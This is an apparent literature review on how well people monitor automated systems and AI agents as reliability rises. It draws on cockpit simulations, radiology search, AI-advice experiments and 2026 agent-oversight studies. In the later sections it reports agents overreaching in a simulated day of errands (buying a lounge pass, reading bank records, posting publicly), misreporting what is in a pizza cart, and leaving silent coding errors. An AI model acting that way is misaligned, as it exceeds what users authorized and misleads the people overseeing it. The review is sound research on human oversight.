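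In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) varied the system's reliability, so theirs is the most direct test among the cockpit simulations. In two studies, participants flew by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays for failures. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would detect a single failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system, and it was worst on the displays that took the most thought to read.

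That last result may matter for delegates, because some of their actions are much harder to judge than others. A user can see at a glance that a basket contains six cartons of milk, but to judge a reply to a friend, she has to read the friend's message, recall how the two of them have been getting along and imagine how the reply will sound.

Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, seems to report the same two studies. It also found that people who expressed more trust and confidence in automation, and said they used it more, monitored worse. Trust may have caused some of the poor monitoring, but poor monitoring probably also caused some of the trust, because a machine looks better to people who miss its errors.

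*System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* describes a simulated hospital task in which participants responded to a system's alerts about a baby's heart rate. The system was unreliable for one group and reliable for another, and for a third it made only one error. Nobody in the third group rejected the incorrect alert. This task is more like approving a delegate's proposals than the gauge task is, because participants accepted or rejected the machine's judgment. But one error per person gives only a weak estimate of how often people miss errors, and that alert may have been a difficult case.

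These findings support the claim about the catch rate, but not the claim about the total number of missed errors. If a machine fails once in three sessions and every user misses the failure, each user has missed one error. A user of the consistently reliable program in the 1993 study missed more than one every ten minutes.

A delegate may also become less reliable without notice, for instance when its developer replaces the underlying model. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid that was initially right either 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points, and participants could report a problem. They did so more often when the drop was larger and when they had watched the aid for longer, up to 100 trials.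 When the drop was small, they reported it less often if the aid had started at 90%.

People had more trouble noticing small declines in the 90% reliable aid than in the 75% reliable one, even though the same loss is proportionally worse for the better aid. A drop from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors by half, while a drop from 75% to 70% raises it by a fifth. Reports rose more steeply with the size of the loss in the 90% condition, so this difficulty was confined to small declines.

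### Searching for things that are hardly ever there

In a cockpit simulation, a person can miss a failure because she was looking elsewhere. That can't explain a miss in visual search research, where the searcher has one picture in front of her and nothing else to do. This research is therefore relevant to the detection chance, *d*, of a user who opens every prompt. Visual search also differs from Mackworth's clock in how long the signal lasts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she decides to move on. A delegate's approval prompt also stays on the screen.

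Since Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues' original experiments in 2005, other researchers have found the same rise in misses with road hazards, luggage X-rays, mammograms and skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe had expert mammographers read the same cancer cases in two settings. The experts missed 30% of the cancers when the cases were mixed into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common. Because the images were the same, the cancers cannot have been harder to see in the first setting. In North American screening, only three or four women in every thousand have cancer.

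Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs used data from a mobile game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 27% of these rare items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

These figures come close to supporting the stronger claim. An item that appeared in exactly 0.15% of bags, and that players missed 73% of the time, would get through in 1.1 bags per thousand. An item in 1% of bags, missed 8% of the time, would get through in 0.8 per thousand. But 0.15% is the upper limit for the rare items and 1% is the lower limit for the common ones. Many of the rare items must have been rarer than that and many of the common ones more common, which would reduce or reverse the difference.

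Mitroff also pointed out that cancer may be present in one mammogram in a hundred, but any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. A delegate's mistakes are similarly varied. If it makes mistakes in 2% of its actions, the wrong size, the wrong week and the wrong tone might each turn up in a small fraction of 1% of actions. If people adjust to the frequency of each kind of target, as Mitroff thinks they do, a user will be worse at finding each kind of error than the overall error rate would suggest.

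Researchers have disagreed somewhat about what the misses mean. When experimenters let people take back their last answer, many misses turned out to be hasty key presses, which people corrected. But Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still frequently missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves. An undo button can help someone who realizes a moment later that she approved the wrong thing, but not someone who never saw the problem.

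### Machines that do more of the job

Other studies vary how much of a task the machine does, which is called its *degree of automation*. A machine might only gather information, or it might also interpret the information, choose what to do and then do it. A calendar program that highlights a clash has a low degree of automation, while a delegate that also picks a new time and writes to everyone has about the highest possible.

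In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They had expected more automation to help while it works and hurt when it fails, a trade-off they named after a lumberjack's saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. The experiments supported this. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and correlated the rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1. With more automation, routine performance was better (0.51), but performance after the automation had broken down was worse (−0.34). People also had a slightly lower workload and a poorer grasp of what was going on.

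The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from interpreting information to choosing the action, as a delegate does. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in that case, but judging by the results listed for each experiment, this figure rests on only two experiments. Both came from Manzey's laboratory, and one is the life-support study described earlier.

In most of the comparisons behind the −0.34, "failure" meant that the automation stopped working and people had to do the job themselves. A user would face the same problem if her delegate went offline the day before a trip and she no longer knew how to book one. The result is much weaker evidence about whether she would notice that a working delegate had booked the wrong week. The meta-analysis also didn't compare more and less reliable machines, so it can't confirm the reliability paradox in either form.

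Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results held outside simple laboratory tasks. All but four of the 18 experiments used students. In an earlier exchange, the two researchers had argued that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks can't show how people will perform in a control room. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested whether the results held for expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. The operators ran test procedures using a computerized aid with either no automation or one of three degrees of it. More automation didn't make them worse at handling failures, and on one measure they understood the situation better. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

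Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their main objection was that the failure was in the simulated plant, where a valve stuck, and not in the aid. An aid that still works can be expected to help people deal with a stuck valve. They also pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real effect. The measure of understanding tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what the readings were. The operators also reported feeling more out of touch at higher degrees of automation.

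The objection about the valve seems right, and it is decisive for delegates, whose users need to catch the aid's own errors. But it doesn't show that the original claim holds in real workplaces, where Wickens and colleagues accepted that the question was still open.

### What brought the checking back

Several groups have reversed the decline, at least for the length of an experiment. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave the automated task back to the person for a while and then let the machine take over again. Monitoring improved both when the task came back on a fixed schedule and when it came back only if the person had been monitoring poorly.

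In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues switched a task between person and computer every ten minutes and found no lasting harm to performance when people took it back. With an AI delegate, a similar handover might mean that the user does one grocery order a month herself, although the delegate would then save her less work.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested the effect of exposing people to failures during training. They taught engineering students to run the simulated life-support system with its diagnostic aid, and told all of them that the aid could be wrong. Only half of the students saw wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, but many still didn't check everything. This suggests that the standard notice that an AI system can make mistakes may not be enough to make people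 check carefully, since the less careful group had received the same kind of warning.

People's tendency to miss rare targets in visual search has proved harder to fix. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. Becker and colleagues later got the benefit with hardly any extra false alarms. They also list other attempts that failed to remove the effect: filming people as they searched, showing them in real time which parts of the display they hadn't looked at, and making them wait before they could answer. The failure of the forced wait suggests that graying out an AI delegate's "approve" button for a few seconds would help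 little.

Airports already use something like the remedy that worked. Many countries require systems that project a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and afterward notify the screener that it was a test. These systems are mainly meant to train screeners and monitor their performance, but Becker and colleagues think the fake threats may also help screeners find real ones.

Their review describes one change that eliminated the low-prevalence effect. Experimenters asked people to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. When there was one, people frequently picked it. A delegate could similarly ask its user which of the day's 20 actions looks most doubtful, rather than whether each one is all right. But when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked really was a target,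 the effect came back. A user who had correctly picked out the odd booking might still decide it was fine.

### Two hours in a laboratory

In the 1993 experiment, each participant went through 192 faults in a total of two hours. That is about as many events as a user who delegates 50 chores a week would see in four weeks, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in the sixth month. Laboratory results also conflict on how monitoring changes with experience. Bailey and Scerbo's participants monitored less well as they gained experience, while those in Bagheri and Jamieson's reanalysis became more efficient. Only studies that follow people for months, as some have done with assisted driving, can show whether checking keeps falling, levels off or recovers.

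The participants also had to do the task the experimenters assigned, so they could not turn on auto-approve, stop opening the log or decide the gauges weren't worth their time. They knew someone was recording their performance, which probably made them check more than they would have at home. But no real plane would run out of fuel or crash if they missed a fault, which probably made them check less. It is hard to guess which influence is stronger.

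The hardest difference to account for is what counted as an error. The experimenters showed participants beforehand what to look for, and the signals were clear-cut, such as an off-center pointer or a T in a display. A delegate's user has no such description and may discover what she wanted only when she sees the result. She has the advantage of knowing her own life, so she may notice at once that Friday at eight is impossible. But the experimenters knew exactly how many faults each person had missed. If a user accepts a dinner invitation that she would have refused on reflection, and then has a tolerable evening, possibly nobody could identify the mistake as one she had missed.

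## Experiments that vary the accuracy of AI advice

In the cockpit simulations, people had to notice that a machine had missed something. A user who sees an approval prompt from an AI delegate instead has to accept or reject a proposal. Experiments on AI advice are closer to this task, and a few of them vary how accurate the advice is.

The best-known experiment is in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School. Dell'Acqua argues that people can make worse decisions with a better AI, which is close to the stronger form of the reliability paradox. He supports this with a mathematical model and an experiment on recruiters, but the two match less closely than the title suggests.

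### How better advice could lead to worse decisions

In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough to interview. An AI gives her a signal between 0 and 1, and good candidates tend to get higher signals. The AI's precision determines how far apart the signals for good and weak candidates lie. From the signal, the recruiter works out the probability *P* that the candidate is good. She can then follow the signal, or make an effort that costs *C* and always reveals the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so she makes the effort only if the signal leaves enough doubt:

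*C* ≤ *P* ≤ 1 − *C*

This is the cost threshold for checking again, applied to one case at a time.

The recruiter is always right if the AI is useless, because she investigates every candidate, or if it is perfect, because she follows it. If the AI is somewhere in between, she sometimes trusts a wrong signal enough not to investigate, so joint accuracy is U-shaped in the AI's precision.

Suppose half of the candidates are good and the effort costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth. The model's formulas then give the following.

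| AI's own accuracy | Cases she investigates | Catch rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 96% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 89% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 81% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 3% | 76% | 0.2% |

The catch rate falls throughout the table, but uncaught errors rise only until the AI is right about 86% of the time. Above that accuracy, uncaught errors fall as the AI improves. So even in this model, the stronger claim would not apply to a delegate that is already nearly always right.

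The left side of the U also depends on assuming that effort makes the recruiter perfectly accurate. Dell'Acqua made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and noted that with imperfect effort the curve would be J-shaped. Suppose the recruiter is right 75% of the time when she investigates, and ignores the signal once she does. Joint accuracy then dips by less than one percentage point, when the AI alone is right about 60% of the time. As the AI improves from 75% to 85%, joint accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. Here, improving the AI lowers joint accuracy only while the AI is much less accurate than the recruiter.

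### What 181 recruiters did

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 job applications for a software position, based only on the candidate's mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a known right answer.

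Recruiters were randomly assigned to get AI advice that was always right, right about 85% of the time, or right about 75% of the time, or to get no advice. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. Recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with their AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

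The table gives the average for recruiters without AI, and the estimated difference from that average for the other groups.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | +3.1 points | +2.1 points | +12.5 points |
| Accuracy on a 10-point scale | 7.08 | +0.29 | +0.08 | +0.76 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | +10.0 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Clicks per application | 8.06 | +0.66 | +0.17 | +0.06 |

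Recruiters did better on average with either imperfect AI than with no AI, although only the weaker AI's advantage was statistically significant. The difference between the two AIs is less certain. The weaker AI's lead of one percentage point in the share of correct decisions could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). On the 10-point scale, which also accounts for how confident recruiters were in each decision, the difference was borderline (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy).

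The clearest difference was that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent 38% less time on each application than those with the 75% accurate AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to open sections of the résumé, so recruiters with the better AI seem to have opened about as much information but spent less time on it.

But they spent about as long as recruiters who had no AI. The recruiters with the weaker AI were the outlier, taking 50% longer than the unaided group. The model doesn't predict this, because a recruiter without advice should already be making the effort on every candidate. Perhaps weighing doubtful advice takes extra time.

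The recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI were right about 74% of the time. They would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, so they did not lose accuracy by trusting the AI too much overall. They rejected 26% of its recommendations, although only about 15% were wrong.

The paper doesn't report how often recruiters accepted wrong advice. This can be estimated from how often they followed the advice (74% of the time for the better AI and 53% for the weaker one) and how often their decisions were correct, but the estimate deserves little weight. It implies that recruiters caught about half of the better AI's errors and about 95% of the weaker AI's, and it is hard to believe that people who got more than a quarter of decisions wrong on their own spotted nearly all of an AI's mistakes. If the estimate were right, recruiters would have repeated the AI's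 error in about 7% of all decisions with the better AI and 1% with the weaker one, which would support even the stronger claim.

The experiment also doesn't show review decay over the job, which took about an hour. The weaker AI's benefit was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second, while the better AI's was 1.9 and then 2.5. The accuracy of the advice affected how people worked from early on, and the effect did not grow. The extra time that recruiters spent with the weaker AI did change, falling from 12.5 seconds to 7.8 without a loss of accuracy.

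### Less effort but better information

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people make less effort when an AI seems sure, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what to do about it. Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, gave the probability that each statement was true, and participants could search for evidence before answering. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win another $20.

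In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and could see the AI's confidence rating for each one. They spent about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when it put the chances at 50%. Dell'Acqua's model assumes this kind of response.

A second stage compared showing the AI's assessment with hiding it. When participants could see it, they consulted outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%, and spent 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48, but their accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much the reduced effort had worsened the information participants had apart from the AI's assessment. Participants' chance of being right on that information alone fell by 0.1 percentage points across all statements, but by 2.7 points for statements that the AI confidently rated false.

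In the best design they found, the system accepted the AI's answer when the AI was confident (a probability below 33% or above 69%) and gave people the remaining statements along with the AI's assessment. This got 74.9% of statements right. Hiding the assessment from people made no significant difference, with 74.7% right.

The loss of effort was too small to justify withholding information from people. The main reason to automate the cases where the AI was confident was that participants overestimated their own knowledge and so overruled the AI too often. Statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time.

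In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate people would be with help from a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. If people saw its assessments and made every decision themselves, they would be right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% with GPT-4o on the same sample of statements. So a better AI would leave fewer errors, even though people would make less effort. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time, so having people review everything would add errors. These estimates assume that people would react to a stated probability as they did in the 2024 experiment.

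Users of a delegate still have reason to review its confident proposals, because they decide what counts as correct. A user who rejects a dinner invitation on reflection is usually right by definition, whereas a fact-checker can wrongly overrule an AI because the truth of a statement doesn't depend on her. The user can still make factual mistakes, such as misreading a date and rejecting a good flight.

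People's response to an AI's record may also be fairly gradual. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that got one, three or five out of ten diagrams wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the success rates they had seen, each use was worth an average of 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell much less than the tool's value did. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not how much people checked its work. But if checking responds as gradually, a small improvement in accuracy is less likely to cause a jump in uncaught errors.

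### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

Advice helps people when it is right and can mislead them when it is wrong, so an average over all cases can hide two opposite effects. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separated these effects in a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity*. People rated the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with different kinds of help from another AI. The main comparison used the 280 sentences about which the assisting AI was least confident, and it judged 60.5% of them correctly.

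| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were much worse at recognizing its mistakes than people who had never seen its work. Quotations without a verdict helped raters when the AI was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong. A delegate could do the same by showing its user the colleague's message and her Friday calendar before it argues for the new time.

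When Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate for at least 80% accuracy, the raters followed the AI's wrong verdicts just as much as without it. This doesn't fit well with a purely economic account, in which people should check more carefully when mistakes cost them more. But some raters may have read everything and found the wrong argument convincing.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the quotations no longer helped. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, did worse than raters without help. This doesn't show that raters had become less careful, because unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% since the earlier round, leaving raters less to gain from the same assistant.

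In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a wider mix of questions, from general knowledge to spotting deception. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

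Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as overreliance. Their results show that the suggestions did not help much when the AI was wrong, but do not show that the suggestions made people worse at handling its mistakes. The second suggestion was sometimes correct when the first was wrong, although participants tended to focus on the first. The comparison used only 122 questions. People without help got just 28.4% of them right, so participants often had little knowledge they could use to catch a mistake.

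Other experiments record what people think before they see the advice, which makes it easier to tell whether wrong advice changed their minds. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed public data and found that wrong advice made people less accurate both in a task about art and in dermatology. In the art task, people who resisted wrong advice better also tended to do worse when the advice was right, so a general distrust of AI would have been a poor remedy.

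*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing court rulings against parties who had not responded. Reviewers followed the assistant's mistakes in a few cases for each legal requirement, but the harm was small compared with the benefit of its correct advice.

### Following wrong advice and checking less

These experiments measure something close to a failure of review, because a person who follows wrong advice has let an error through. But following wrong advice doesn't by itself show review decay, which is a decline over time, because people can do it the first time they see such advice. To show decay, an experiment would have to keep the AI's error rate and the difficulty of the cases constant, and find that the same people accepted more errors later on, for example in the second month than in the first. The DeepMind study compares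 people who saw a verdict with people who didn't, so it doesn't show whether reviewing gets worse over time.

The right remedy depends on why a user accepts a wrong flight. She may not have opened the details, or she may have read the delegate's explanation and believed it. A well-timed reminder might help in the first case. In the second, it would only make her reread the explanation, and she would do better to see the flight times first. An approval log would look the same in both cases. Recording her time and clicks helps distinguish them, although someone who knows exactly what she wants may also approve quickly.

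Persuasive explanations can also lead people to check less, because a user who often finds the delegate's explanations sound has a reason to read the next one less critically. Only Liu's reanalysis of a chess study comes close to showing how people respond when a familiar adviser changes. After the AI's quality dropped, people's performance fell sharply and then partly recovered. The data covered only ten trials after the drop, and in chess a bad move often becomes obvious within a few turns.

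As in the cockpit simulations, participants had to deal with every case, even if they only copied the AI's answer. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how far the review rate would fall if people were free to stop looking. Experiments with agents that take actions can test this more directly.

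## Experiments with agents that act for people

In 2026, several research groups had people oversee agents that wrote code, ordered food or ran a traveler's errands. Participants approved or corrected the agents' actions, much as a delegate's user does. Most of the studies were small, and their agents made mistakes far more often than a good delegate would.

### Silent errors in a coding task

The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* led to an experiment in which 36 people who knew some Python worked with a coding agent. Each had six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, failed the automatic checks for another, and contained a silent error that passed the checks for the remaining one. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, they could read it, run it on their own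 examples or question the agent about it.

One task was to total each member's charges and refunds, but the agent silently ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second. Success depended heavily on the task. Nine of 12 people fixed the refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes.

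In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed an error, they had gone beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 of those cases they added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk that mattered for the task, and 35 of those efforts produced evidence that could have exposed the error. In five cases, the participant had that evidence but didn't see what it meant.

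The review rate, *r*, was about 92% in both rounds, but the share of reviewed errors that people fixed rose from 30% to 56%. A company that logged only whether users ran a test would have concluded that nearly all of them were careful.

Seeing the results may not account for all of the improvement in round two. Participants also had more practice by then, and the study had no comparison group without feedback. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions," a suspicion that a delegate's user would seldom have.

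People who missed an error rarely suspected it. In 34 of 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on tasks with silent errors barely changed after participants saw their results, from 4.17 to 4.09. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated their checking almost a full point higher, on average, on the task where they succeeded. Asking users whether they are sure would therefore probably reveal little about whether they missed an error, but asking whether they checked more carefully than usual might help.

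The catch rate rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of AI delegates, people will not learn to review well just by delegating for months.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

According to the attentional account of complacency, people should check more after they notice a failure. The coding experiment gives a first hint of how long this effect lasts. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came between the two.

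If this difference is real, a single success is enough to end the extra caution that follows a failure. A user whose delegate fails to book a table on Monday would check its next action closely and, if that one succeeded, go back to glancing at the rest.

The evidence for this is weak. The figure of 1 in 11 comes from six people. The tasks also differed between positions, and some were much harder than others, although the difference in results remained after adjusting for difficulty. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent errors after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

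The idea that alertness simply wore off also doesn't explain why the rate fell to 9%. People whose alertness had worn off should have returned to about 39%, the rate among participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round. Chance probably produced part of the gap. The 50% rate immediately after a failure is only 11 points above 39%, so it is uncertain whether the failure helped much. *Looks Fine to Me* calls the result suggestive and recommends larger studies that vary the timing of warnings.

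The gain between rounds may be a better sign of what makes people check. Participants learned from a visible failure that the agent could be wrong, but they learned from the results after round one that they had missed something themselves. Training with failures worked similarly in the life-support experiments. A delegate's user learns nothing about her own reviewing when a card is declined, but she might learn more if the wrong groceries arrive after she approved the basket.

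### A simulated day of errands

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used chores much closer to those of a personal delegate. In the study, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving an inbox, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions served the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and announcing the trip in public.

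One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first. It let eight go ahead and sent ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

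| | Prompts per person | Overreach, as a share of prompts | Overreach approved when prompted | Overreach carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18 | 39% | 40% | 40% |
| Automated review | 10 | 70% | 46% | 46% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 52% | 67% | 60% |

People who had to approve everything allowed 96 of 238 overreach actions (about 40%) and 94% of the required actions, so they could tell the two kinds apart to some extent. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, long enough to read a one-line description.

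The automated review removed eight prompts, so a much larger share of the remaining prompts involved overreach. Participants knew the assistant would ask only when it was unsure. They caught slightly less overreach than the first group, although the low-prevalence effect might suggest they would catch more. This is only weak evidence about the effect of prevalence, because overreach was common in every group and the groups differed in other ways.

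#### Why standing rules did worse

Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 15 others went through automatically, under rules that allowed that kind of action.

Selection may partly explain the high approval rate. Strict people who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about it, so those who did get prompts were more lenient on average. But this can't be the main explanation, because even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked, the group let through 148 of 245 (60%), compared with 40% for people who were asked to approve every action.

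Yan could not identify the reason. People who have just set rules may feel protected and take a prompt as a sign that the rules are working. Nineteen of the 35 people in this group joined late and were not randomly assigned, but the difference was larger without them. The comparison with automated review is less certain than the one with full approval, because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

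Only 10 of 35 people chose a "never" rule for private information, though it would have blocked two overreach actions and no useful ones. Participants did not know in advance what would happen that day, so "ask first" was a sensible choice, but it protects users only if they judge the prompt well. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

#### Overreach the user might welcome

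Some approvals of overreach may not have been mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 30 of the 34 people in the first group approved it. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travelers would be glad of it. Without that action, the group's approval rate for overreach falls from 40% to 32%.

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students delegated five everyday tasks to an agent called OpenClaw. The aim was to study the regret people feel about actions they would not have authorized, even when the output was correct.

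Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants whether an assistant should ever do certain things unasked, such as reading their private messages. Their answers allow a closer measure of real mistakes. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts concerned a kind of overreach that the participant had said should never happen, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the particular case. Approving also had no real consequences, because no real money or messages were involved.

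### Clearer displays

A better display might help people who look at a prompt and still miss the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent chores, such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs of that task, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant ordering pizza and side dishes read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed this, although the cart held only two.

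The second study compared ways of summarizing the agent's work. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's steps looked reasonable. Participants did worst with a flowchart of the steps, and best with a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

In the final study, participants judged finished answers, half of them wrong, using either the ordinary log or a new display that listed the task's requirements. The display marked whether the agent had met each requirement and linked to the relevant screenshot. When participants correctly spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the log, a difference too small to be good evidence of an improvement. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more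 confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the log.

Going by the paper's averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had rejected when they used the log. So the new display seems to have made participants faster and more confident without making them any more likely to catch a wrong answer. But with only 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in detection, and its estimates for time and confidence are also very uncertain.

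The marks may have caused some of the false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made them by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer, and several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

#### More facts in the prompt

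*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) based its displays on a trusted record of what the agent had done. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices.

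Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about proposals like this, half of which were unsafe. Four groups of 20 saw different prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
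| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The effect of the last step, which only rearranged those facts, is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is a reduction in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. This helps to reconcile the study with the browser experiments, where people using the ordinary log already had the full record and arranging it better did not clearly improve their accuracy.

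A grocery prompt could do the same by stating that last week's order included food for a party. This would work less well for the dinner invitation. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, an unsafe action broke a restriction that the user had stated, so the prompt could repeat the restriction. The woman in the earlier example never told her delegate that she wanted to avoid the dinner, so no record of its actions could remind her of that.

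The timing of a confirmation request also affects how much work a review takes. In the experiment for *When Should Users Check?*, 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Asking for confirmation at selected points during a task, instead of only at the end, reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. When users catch a mistake early, the agent has fewer later steps to redo.

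### When errors are common

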